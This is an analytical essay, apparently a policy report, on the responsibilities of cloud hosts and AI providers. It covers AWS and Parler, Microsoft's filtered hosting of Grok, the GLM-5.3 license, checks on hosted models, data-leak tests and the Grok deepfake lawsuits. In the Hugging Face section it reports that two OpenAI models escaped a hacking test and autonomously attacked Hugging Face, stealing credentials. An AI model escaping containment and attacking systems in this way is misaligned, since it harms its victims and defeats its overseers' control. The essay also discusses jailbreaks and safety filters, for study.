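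Both companies acted under public pressure. Balasubramani doubted that Amazon would have suspended Parler without the riot and the publicity. Microsoft faced months of protests by its own staff, and The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access* reports that a dozen employees were fired or arrested. Pressure doesn't make either decision wrong, but if companies act only under pressure, an abuse nobody has publicized may continue.

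### Whether clouds should be utilities

Parler's suspension led some people to argue that cloud companies should have to serve everyone, as electricity companies do. AWS had about a third of the world market, by Parler's account, and many well-known online services depended on it. Customers build their software around one cloud's tools and cannot switch quickly. One company's refusal can also deter others from taking the customer, as Parler said had happened to it. On this view, a few executives can silence a lawful business without a trial. Balasubramani considered that a real problem, though he thought Parler was a poor example of it.

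Amazon replied that Parler had plenty of other hosts available, which Parler conceded in its own complaint. Goldman added that relying on a single supplier for something essential was a bad business decision. He also pointed out that Amazon ran legal risks by continuing to serve Parler once it knew that users were inciting violence, because Section 230 is no defense to a federal criminal charge.

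Amazon was right that rivals existed, but Parler took six weeks to move to one. That was long enough for its readers to form new habits, and a less well-known company might not have survived. A new host also could not by itself restore Parler to Apple's and Google's app stores. Still, the delay is a better argument for longer notice than for a permanent duty to serve. Even under the old carriage cases, a company could turn away customers who endangered others.

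Longer notice can do harm, as Amazon told the court. Thirty days' notice from January 9 would have kept the threats online through the inauguration. A rule could let a host suspend service immediately in an emergency but require it to give reasons and hear an appeal soon afterward. Parler would still have gone offline on January 10, but it could have appealed to Amazon as well as going to court, where it could rely only on a contract Amazon had written.

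## Microsoft's hosting of Grok

On September 29, 2025, four days after announcing that it had cut off services to Unit 8200, Microsoft made Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, available to its cloud customers. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), the model's entry in the Azure catalog, described it as "less aligned" than the other models Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly, and more likely to produce harmful content. Microsoft had judged a customer's conduct in the Unit 8200 case, but here it judged another company's product and chose to sell it with safeguards and a warning.

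### From Grok 3 to a restricted preview

Microsoft began offering an earlier model, Grok 3, on May 19, 2025. A week before, an "unauthorized modification" had made the Grok chatbot on X, Musk's social network, keep bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, according to Wiggers (2025) in *xAI’s Grok 3 comes to Microsoft Azure*. His TechCrunch article, quoted in Slashdot's *xAI's Grok 3 Comes To Microsoft Azure*, described the Azure version as "decidedly more locked down" than the one on X. But Sambasivam (2025), in *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*, presented Microsoft's content filter as an option that customers could turn up for a public app or down for "maximum openness for research".

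Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's instructions on X. According to PolitiFact, the new instructions included a direction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok was soon posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had experimented with the instructions to find the cause and blamed a few lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

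xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, a day after it noticed the posts. It published no safety report at the time, although it had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments, as Fortune (2025) pointed out.

Microsoft had been preparing to launch Grok 4 on Azure. In *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, Warren (2025) reported for The Verge that the posts had "set off alarm bells" inside the company. Microsoft spent July red teaming the model (attacking it to find weaknesses), and one source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft then planned a private preview for a handful of customers. By contrast, it had rushed to offer a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek earlier that year. Warren relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft would not comment on the record. The findings in the September catalog entry are consistent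 with his account, but they don't show how bad the early results were.

### What Microsoft added

Microsoft first ran its own safety tests. In its release post, it wrote that it had also worked with xAI over the previous month to "enhance responsible design", but it did not say whether xAI had changed the model itself.

Microsoft's results looked worse than xAI's. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on August 20, reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests. The rate stayed at or below 1 percent when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. When the model could use tools, it answered 14 percent of a set of malicious tasks. xAI concluded that Grok 4 posed a low risk of malicious use, while Microsoft found that it scored lower than other Azure models on safety and jailbreak tests. Both findings could be correct, because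 a model can pose a low risk by xAI's standard and still be less safe than its competitors.

Microsoft put its findings in the catalog entry, where a developer choosing a model would see them. It warned that Grok 4 might produce explicit content more readily than other models and that Microsoft's filter might miss some kinds of harm. It told customers to run their own evaluations before using the model in a product.

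The filter itself was now on by default. It consists of separate AI models that rate text as safe, low, medium or high for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. They check the prompt before it reaches Grok and the answer after Grok writes it. If either is rated medium or high, the customer's software receives an error message instead of an answer. By default, Microsoft also screens prompts for jailbreaks and answers for copyrighted text and code. Such filters can flag harmless text. Microsoft's sample code for handling a blocked request uses, as its example, a sentence about practicing knife skills by chopping tomatoes.

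The release post warned that Grok 4 "is not a deploy and forget model" and asked customers to add their own checks and monitor its output. Microsoft charged $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens, including the filter, both 83 percent more than the prices it had announced for Grok 3. The increase does not measure the cost of the safeguards, since customers were also paying for a newer model.

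Microsoft became stricter with later versions. In February 2026 it added Grok 4.1 Fast with a safety prompt that customers cannot disable, according to *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026). In its entry for a later model, *grok-4.3*, Microsoft replaced "less aligned" with "less safe". It had told Grok 4 customers they "should" use safety instructions and the filter, but it required Grok 4.3 customers to use both. It also conceded that these safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks".

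### What customers could switch off

According to Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure, every customer can adjust the filter's severity threshold to block only the worst text or milder text too, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn off any part of the filter. Only customers with a Microsoft account team can apply for full control, and that group is currently closed to new customers. The same rules probably apply to Grok, because Microsoft's general guide to custom filters lists xAI among the developers it covers.

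A small research group that wants Grok to generate realistic extremist posts, perhaps to train a detector, could therefore loosen the filter but not remove it. In May, Microsoft had advertised openness for this kind of customer. The group could still go to xAI directly, but xAI applies other filters.

### Who answers when hosts differ

The safeguards around a model can substantially change its behavior even when the weights stay the same. xAI reported that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" how often Grok 4 answers harmful requests, because the model reasons about the policy before replying. Similar instructions reduced its dishonesty and political bias. xAI also runs filters that reject requests involving biological and chemical weapons, self-harm, and child sexual abuse material. xAI's model card gives no refusal, honesty, or bias scores for the model without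 these safeguards.

A host that runs the same weights as the developer may not provide the same safeguards. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025), its entry for a cheaper related model, notes that xAI's own API adds a fixed reminder of the safety policy to the system prompt. If Microsoft tested Grok 4 without such a reminder, that could explain part of the gap between the two companies' results. Microsoft has not described its tests in enough detail to rule this out.

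When X's chatbot made the Hitler posts, it was running on a version of Grok 3, which Microsoft had been selling on Azure since May. If xAI was right to blame the chatbot's instructions, an Azure customer could have used Grok 3 all summer without seeing anything similar. But a customer who wrote equally bad instructions and left the optional filter off could have gotten similar posts. No published test compares Grok on Azure with Grok on xAI's own service side by side, so the size of the difference is unknown.

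Suppose a history tutor built on Grok 4 through Azure praises Hitler to a pupil. xAI trained the model, the application developer wrote the tutor's instructions, and Microsoft's filter let the answer through. Microsoft would point out that it had warned the developer and told it to test the model. The developer could reply that it had paid for a filter meant to catch hateful text.

The answer may also depend on which Microsoft product the customer used. When Microsoft sells Grok through its Azure catalog, it manages the service and bills the customer. Microsoft also offers Grok in Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, but states that those models run outside its own systems, and customers must accept xAI's terms before using them. In September 2026 Microsoft began testing Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with xAI as a subprocessor, a supplier that handles data on Microsoft's behalf.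 Shintaku (2026), a Microsoft employee, writes in the blog post *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint* that Microsoft's own privacy and security commitments cover this arrangement. SpaceXAI is xAI's newer name.

A sensible rule would make each company answer for the part it controls. xAI would be responsible for the weights, Microsoft for its filter and fixed prompt, and the customer for its own instructions. But proving which part failed can be difficult. xAI could trace the Hitler posts to particular lines in the instructions because it could change them and rerun the model. A customer using Grok 4.1 Fast on Azure cannot remove Microsoft's safety prompt to see whether it caused a bad answer or a needless refusal. Microsoft can run that test, so it should have to investigate when a customer reports a problem.

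### After the image scandal

In January 2026, xAI faced a worldwide backlash because people were using Grok to undress women and children in photographs (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, according to Senator Wyden's office. There is no public record of Microsoft or another major cloud company suspending Grok over the scandal, or explaining why it didn't.

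Microsoft expanded its offering instead. In a February 27 post, it declared Grok 4 "generally available", its label for a product that businesses can rely on in production. It also introduced Grok 4.1 Fast and warned that the new model might be more likely to produce explicit content. The post did not mention the scandal, so it is unclear whether the compulsory safety prompt was a response to it. Oracle also offered the new model on its cloud. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast* documentation describes the model's speed and accuracy but includes no safety findings.

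Microsoft had a reasonable argument for keeping Grok. The Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 models in its catalog accept images but produce only text. Removing them would have penalized xAI and cut off Azure customers who had nothing to do with the abuse, without stopping anyone from making an image on X. But the scandal was evidence about how carefully xAI released its products, and a host that relies partly on a developer's safeguards has reason to consider that.

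In the new Office feature, organizations' administrators must switch Grok on, and Microsoft's own instructions govern its answers, according to Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot*. During testing, this use of Grok is unavailable in the European Union, Britain and a few other European countries.

### A second check by an interested company

The case for letting a host vet models is strong when the developer has published little. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, customers had to trust xAI, whose chatbot had just praised Hitler. Microsoft could test the model privately and delay its own release, and it had reason to be careful because a wrong decision could lose it business customers. Its warnings also gave those customers information that xAI had an obvious reason not to advertise. Microsoft tested the model before anyone built an Azure product on it, so it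 could prevent harm instead of responding to complaints.

It is harder to tell how much harm Microsoft's vetting prevented. xAI was already selling Grok 4 through its own API, so the delay on Azure mainly affected customers who wanted to buy from Microsoft. Microsoft later offered Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4.2, Grok 4.3 and a Grok model for writing code, even though it reached the same "less safe" verdict on all of them. After the first delay, the vetting served mainly to warn customers rather than to block models. A warning can help a bank choose a model for customer service, but it does little to stop someone who wants a model that is easy to jailbreak, and who might even find the published jailbreak scores useful.

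The main objection is that Microsoft competes with the companies it judges. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) reports that Microsoft has begun using its own MAI models in place of some OpenAI and Anthropic models for selected tasks in Excel and Outlook. Microsoft was also a partner of OpenAI, and Musk had named it as a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI. A "less safe" label on Grok could steer customers toward models in which Microsoft has a larger stake. xAI cannot easily contest the label, because the label compares Grok with models that Microsoft chose.

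Microsoft's conduct offers little evidence that it wanted to hurt xAI. Warren reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed to bring Grok 3 to Azure, and that Microsoft wanted to be known as the company that hosts everyone's models. It has since kept adding Grok to its products. Microsoft may instead be tempted, for commercial reasons, to approve a popular model despite bad results.

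The disagreement is partly about what counts as a defect. Musk marketed Grok as a model willing to answer questions that others refuse, and a filter that blocks lawful sexual or hateful text removes part of what he was selling. Customers can still get such text from xAI, so Microsoft's filter limits their choice only modestly. It would matter much more if every large cloud applied the same filter and xAI had no service of its own.

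Microsoft has partly addressed the complaint about secret standards by publishing safety scores alongside its catalog entries. But its entries for Grok don't state what score would keep a model out, so neither xAI nor a customer can check whether Microsoft would reject one of its own models for the same result. Microsoft could fix this by publishing a minimum score and applying it to both Grok and its own MAI models. But requiring a published minimum only from hosts that already publish their findings would be a mistake, because it would give those hosts a reason to publish as little as Oracle does.

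## Open-weight models served by many hosts

xAI decides which clouds may sell Grok 4, because it has kept the weights private. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that choice. Any company with enough hardware can then sell the model, and it can keep the developer's rules about use, write its own or have none.

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model for programming. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, Z.ai planned to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while a few security firms got early access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were released.

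### What the GLM-5.3 license demands

Z.ai published the weights on August 25 under its own license. Its previous models came with the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The new license copies most of the MIT text and adds one condition, according to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze.

The condition applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service business", meaning it sells access to inference or fine-tuning and lets customers control the inputs, settings or training data. If the company and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months, it "must pass Z.AI's security review" before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works, but must do so "reasonably". *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the clause and points out that the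 license never defines "affiliates". A startup partly owned by Amazon could not be sure whether Amazon's revenue counts as its own.

A company is exempt from the review if it builds the model into a finished product or only relays requests to a model that someone else hosts. The second exemption covers routers such as OpenRouter. Read literally, it also covers a large cloud company that passes its customers' requests to a small host instead of running GLM-5.3 itself.

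The clause covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others, but hardly any independent hosts. It also sets no rules for the people who use the model. MiniMax's M3 license prohibits certain uses, but MiniMax would have to rely on hosts to notice violations. For GLM-5.3, each host decides which lawful uses to allow.

The obvious reason for a security review is the model's skill at hacking. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says this skill developed "faster than we expected" during training. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 solved 84.5 percent of 1,507 tasks, slightly more than the best American models. It did less well on ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent against 24.4 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and 78.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

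Some evidence suggests that open models are less dangerous than such scores imply. In July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running code of its choosing on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2 percent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, so its failure is weak evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do.

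Even if the danger is real, the clause's revenue threshold is a poor measure of risk, since a small host without a security team is probably more likely than Microsoft to serve a hacker unknowingly. The largest clouds, however, are best placed to take paying customers from Z.ai's own service. Alibaba and Tencent also exceed the threshold, and both publish competing models. Other Chinese developers make commercial demands openly. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell inference or fine-tuning to sign a commercial agreement, and MiniMax requires one from companies above a revenue threshold. Z.ai could use its review for commercial advantage too, by delaying a competitor or approving a cloud company only in return for a share of its sales.

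In Z.ai's defense, the clause doesn't require payment, and the largest cloud providers could give the most people access to the model. If Z.ai published its criteria and approved competitors that met them, the commercial explanation would look much weaker. As a safety measure, though, the review can do little about people who download the weights directly, and the weights had been downloaded more than 94,000 times by September 2.

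A cloud company that doesn't want to submit to the review can instead host GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released under the plain MIT license. According to noze, people were downloading it almost five times as often as the larger model.

### Where a refused customer goes

If one host turns a customer away, the customer can easily find another at the same price. Laurent (2026), in *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash*, found that Cloudflare and Z.ai both charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3. OpenRouter listed it for $1.15 and $3.50. Doubleword, an independent host, charges the same as Z.ai for immediate answers and half as much for customers who can wait. Some hosts sell versions of open-weight models with the refusals removed.

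When some hosts refuse a harmful use, total use falls by *r* × (1 − *m*), where *r* is the share of that use that goes through those hosts and *m* is the share of refused customers who move to another host.

| Share of refused customers who move | Fall in use if refusing hosts carried 50 percent of it | Fall in use if refusing hosts carried 90 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.5 percent |
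| 80 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| 20 percent | 40 percent | 72 percent |

Persuading more hosts to refuse barely helps when nearly everyone switches to another host. When Amazon took Parler offline, its users mostly went to similar platforms, and switching to another host of the same model takes less effort than joining a new social network. The top row is probably the most accurate for a determined customer.

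Whether a customer who is refused moves to another host depends on how much the use is worth to them and how much money and effort moving takes. Suppose a fraud ring uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month to write messages to its victims. At Z.ai's prices, it pays $228. If every host but one refuses and the last one triples its price, the ring pays $684. A ring that steals $20,000 a month will hardly notice the extra $456. But a spammer who needs a hundred times as many tokens would pay $45,600 more, which could wipe out the profit if each message earns almost nothing. A teenager who wants insults to send to a classmate may give up at the first refusal because opening another account is too much trouble.

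If the last host also refuses, the ring must run the model itself, which costs much more. Z.ai published most of the weights at one byte each, so GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters fill about 750 gigabytes of memory. If a server that large rents for $20 an hour, running it all month costs $14,400. The ring could cut that to $1,200 by running it two hours a night, but it would also need someone who knew how to set it up. These requirements might stop a small gang, though not a government or a large criminal organization. Getting the last few hosts to refuse can therefore matter more than persuading all the others.

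Some hosts also offer a more limited service than others. Featherless' *zai-org/GLM-5.3* (2026) lists a context size, the amount of text the model can take in at once, of 32,000 tokens, while GLM-5.3 can handle about a million. If the only willing host had such a limit, it would hinder a hacker who needed the model to read a large program, but not a fraudster writing short emails.

Customers with good reasons for a request also have to find another host if theirs refuses it. A novelist can usually spend an afternoon looking, but a company under attack may not have the time.

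### Hugging Face's defense against an intruder

Hugging Face runs the website where many developers, including Z.ai, publish their weights. In July 2026 an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the company processes datasets. The intruder stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack.

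Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. Its staff first tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

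At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts OpenAI's announcement on July 21 that the intruders were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one. The models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. No provider could have prevented the attack by refusing a customer, since no customer had asked for it, and the refusals affected only Hugging Face.

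Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in an interview with Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

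Both men went further than the company's report, which said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Delangue also runs a business built on open models. The incident shows that filters can block a defender during an attack, but not how many attackers they stop. A provider could instead verify security teams in advance and relax its filters for them. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, but registration helps only companies that complete it before they are attacked.

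Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware. For a company that can't afford a server with 750 gigabytes of memory, the quickest substitute is a host that doesn't filter security work. The company would have to trust that host with its logs and any passwords in them. Even so, the need for such a substitute is a good safety argument for having at least some neutral hosts.

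### The dispute over restricting open weights

The attack came during an argument in Washington about open-weight models. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to block the distribution of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone reported a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. It had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards were strong enough. In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone could download. American companies could fairly complain that the government was holding back their models while a foreign competitor gave its own away.

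Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on the Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have effectively barred American companies from using the Chinese models without a license.

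Anthropic and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, both opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company had never advocated such a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted governments to limit exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

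OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sounded more alarmed in August. He posted a link to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best available models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

All these companies had money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with open-weight models, while Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them. Amodei's position is also less permissive than it first appears, because a testing requirement is harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones. If testers find a problem in a closed model after its release, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't take back the copies people have already downloaded, so it has to find every serious problem before release.

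The American government can't easily enforce a testing rule against a developer in Beijing. It could more easily forbid American companies to host models it hasn't approved, because hosts are easy to find and have offices and bank accounts. Customers who wanted an unapproved model would then have to use a foreign host or run the model themselves. The fraud example suggests that this would deter casual users and some small criminals, but not well-funded attackers.

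The effect on defenders would depend on the rule's wording. If the rule covered only companies that sell access to a model, Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An Entity List ban could have prevented that use. Smaller companies that rely on a host would lose access either way.

A hosting ban would also give officials considerable power over which developers could reach American customers. They might approve domestic models quickly and leave foreign ones waiting for months, regardless of test results. Published standards and deadlines would reduce that risk. The government could also limit the rule to models that score above a set threshold on tests such as ExploitBench, which would exempt most open-weight models.

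### Checking which model a host runs

A host that refuses nothing may still fail to serve the model it advertises, and one common reason is compression. Within about a week of GLM-5.3's release, other developers had published several versions that store each weight in four bits instead of eight. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. The compressed model needs about half as much memory, so a host can run it on fewer chips.

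When a host compresses a model by rounding its weights, the probability of each possible next token changes slightly. This rarely matters in a short answer, but in a long programming task, one different token near the start can change much of what the model writes afterward. Compression is a reasonable way to lower prices if the host discloses it, but a host that conceals it is charging for something the customer didn't get. Hosts can also add hidden instructions to the prompt or substitute a cheaper model.

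One strange answer doesn't prove that any of this has happened, because a model picks its tokens partly at random. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a statistical test that compares many answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model. Comparing answers position by position, the auditor then calculates the average similarity between pairs of the host's answers (*H*), pairs of the trusted copy's answers (*T*), and mixed pairs with one answer from each (*M*). The test score is *H* + *T* − 2*M*.

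If the host runs the genuine model, mixed pairs should be about as similar as the others. If all three averages are 60 percent, the score is zero. If mixed pairs match only 50 percent of the time, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0, or 0.2. To see whether chance could explain a score of 0.2, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random piles and recalculates the score. If random piles almost never score that high, the host is probably serving something different.

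Gao and her co-authors tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. The test could not identify the cause. A host might have swapped the model, compressed it or used different settings.

The newer test by Mei and colleagues allows for differences in temperature, but both kinds of test can miss changes that a host makes. Short test questions will not reveal that a host has reduced the amount of text the model can read. A dishonest host could also learn to recognize the auditor's questions and use the genuine model only for those. Routers can make this harder by hiding test questions among their customers' ordinary requests.

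Sometimes the developer itself conceals which model people are using. Before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3-Flash, it offered the model free on OpenRouter under the name "Ox Alpha". Users spent days guessing who had made it. Brand and Lambert think the secrecy built excitement and made people less likely to suspect Z.ai of tuning the model to do well on benchmarks. Users knew the model was anonymous but could not judge whether to trust its maker with their prompts.

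Whether a host serves the genuine model affects safety as well as value. Z.ai tested the version of GLM-5.3 that it published. If a host compresses the model or adds instructions, the results may no longer reflect how it behaves, and only the host may know about the change.

### Two million planted secrets

Customers also have to trust a host's promises about their data. HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, tested such promises from July to November 2026. He and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a fake secret such as a password, a unique web address or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. They used each secret in only one prompt to one provider, so if anyone later tried to use it, they could tell which provider had leaked it (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*).

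At least three providers showed signs of a breach that they apparently hadn't noticed. The researchers also found resellers that logged prompts and services that ignored customers' privacy settings. On November 22 OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label, which marks services that don't routinely store prompts, from 125 endpoints. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter said that it had suffered no breach itself and had notified customers who might be affected. It plans to run similar tests regularly, and endpoints must pass a check to regain the label.

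Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, concluded that OpenRouter's no-retention setting was "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". He blamed providers that had broken their promises and denied that there had been a security breach. He is right that a router's label can't make a provider delete data. But the Dragos findings also include thefts, which had gone on for months according to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. An intruder inside a provider's systems can copy prompts as they arrive, even if the provider deletes them a second later.

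The method detects theft only when the thief tries to use a fake password. Someone who collects prompts for the business secrets in them, or to train a model, might never do that, so a provider that passed the test could still be leaking data. The test also doesn't show which model a provider runs.

Rašić advises customers to decide which providers they trust and restrict the router to those. That is sensible, but OpenRouter lists more than 80 providers, and a small company can't inspect their security. It would have to rely on the router or on researchers like Moore.

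OpenRouter's decision had more effect than one host's refusal of a customer, because it cut off the providers' business. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) cites a post on X in identifying one of the three providers as apparently Phala, which sells private inference. Phala's protections should have prevented the theft, but the breached server ran in a mode that bypassed them. OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day. It sent none after November 11, eleven days before the public announcement.

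A router with that much influence can enforce standards that neither the model's developer nor an individual customer could. It could require providers to serve models faithfully and describe their data policies honestly, while staying neutral about what customers ask. It could also misuse its influence by removing a provider for commercial reasons and calling it a security measure. Outsiders could check the router's reasons if it named the providers it removed and published the evidence. As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three it removed, so its announcement did not help people who bought inference directly from those companies.

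## Grok in third-party apps, and Minnesota's nudification law

In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI over sexual images that someone had allegedly made of them with an app built on Grok. xAI already faced investigations over images people had made with Grok directly. In May, Minnesota passed a law that makes a company liable if its service undresses someone in a photograph, whether or not the company knew.

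### How many images Grok made

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could reply to a woman's photo with "@grok put her in a bikini". Grok would post the altered picture publicly, and she would get a notification. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) cites an estimate that requests reached 6,700 an hour. On January 8, xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers. About a week later it announced technical measures against sexualized edits of real people, though some users could still make them. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok.

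The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million over nine days, counting only images of women.

Both estimates include images in which nobody was nude, and some of the people shown may have consented or never existed, so neither figure is a count of victims. Ages are also hard to judge from a picture. AI Forensics, a French nonprofit, found that 2 percent of Grok's images showed people who looked 18 or younger, a group that includes some adults. But even if only one in ten of the images the Times counted was a nonconsensual edit of a real woman, that would be 180,000 in nine days.

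### The "middleman" theory

In December 2025, an anonymous message warned one of the Tennessee teenagers that explicit images of her were circulating online. Someone she knew had made them from ordinary photographs, including one from her school yearbook. Police arrested him and found that he had made similar images of at least 18 other girls and traded them for sexual images of other children. Loller (2026) reported in *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk's xAI* that the teenagers allege he used an app that had bought access to Grok and served as a "cut-out or middleman".

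Their lawyers argue in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on March 16, that an image made by Grok is "the model's own creation", because the user writes a prompt but controls none of the steps that follow. They also allege that when a request arrives through an outside app, xAI's servers still produce the image and xAI still gets paid. They therefore claim that xAI itself produced and distributed child sexual abuse material, and that it licensed Grok to apps, often foreign ones, to try to "outsource the liability". The claims also include defective design and negligence.

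If the lawyers have the facts right, the theory is a good fit for a developer that runs its own model. The app collected the customer's money, but xAI made the picture on its own machines and could have refused to. The theory fits poorly if the app's owner downloaded a model and ran it elsewhere.

That weakness became important on July 7, when the plaintiffs amended their complaint. They added Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion image models, and said the app on the abuser's phone had relied on Stability's tools. An app can use models from several companies, so xAI may still have been involved, but the plaintiffs will have to show which model made which image. Stability generally can't see what people ask its published models to do, so the plaintiffs criticize how it trained them. They say Stability filtered sexual images out of the training data for one version,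 found that users disliked the result, and relaxed the restrictions in later versions, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.

Two more plaintiffs joined at the same time. One, a woman in Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok directly to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from a single photo of her at about age 11. Her lawyer says police told her that the stepfather chose Grok because it complied more readily than other models. If so, other companies' refusals led him to switch to xAI but didn't stop him. xAI allegedly sent only one report about her to the national clearinghouse for such material and left out the images and the stepfather's internet address.

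xAI has not publicly answered the middleman theory, and there is no public ruling on it. Its likely defense is that the app's owner, not xAI, dealt with the abuser. Its parent company, SpaceX, warned investors that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. In other cases, xAI has stressed that its terms forbid undressing real people and that it enforces them. It says that in 2026 it has suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the clearinghouse. It has also sued users. These measures show some effort, but they mostly concern people with xAI accounts, and an app's customers may not have one.

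Four other people have filed a class action over images Grok made of them. xAI asked the judge to move that case to Texas, as X's terms of service require, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

### Whether Section 230 covers generated content

Section 230's protection for other people's content doesn't apply if the service helped create or develop that content, even "in part". DiResta and Szóka think Grok does this when it undresses someone in an image, so xAI would get no protection.

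In *Bouck v. Meta*, a federal judge in California applied similar reasoning to advertisements. Investors had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative, an AI tool that turns an advertiser's message into finished text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have written the ads without the scammers' prompts, but held that the wording was "still the creation of Meta". Goldman writes in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the ruling can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover what a model newly creates, as opposed to material it copies word for word.

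On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of fraud. Those plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Section 230 covers the distribution of other people's content.

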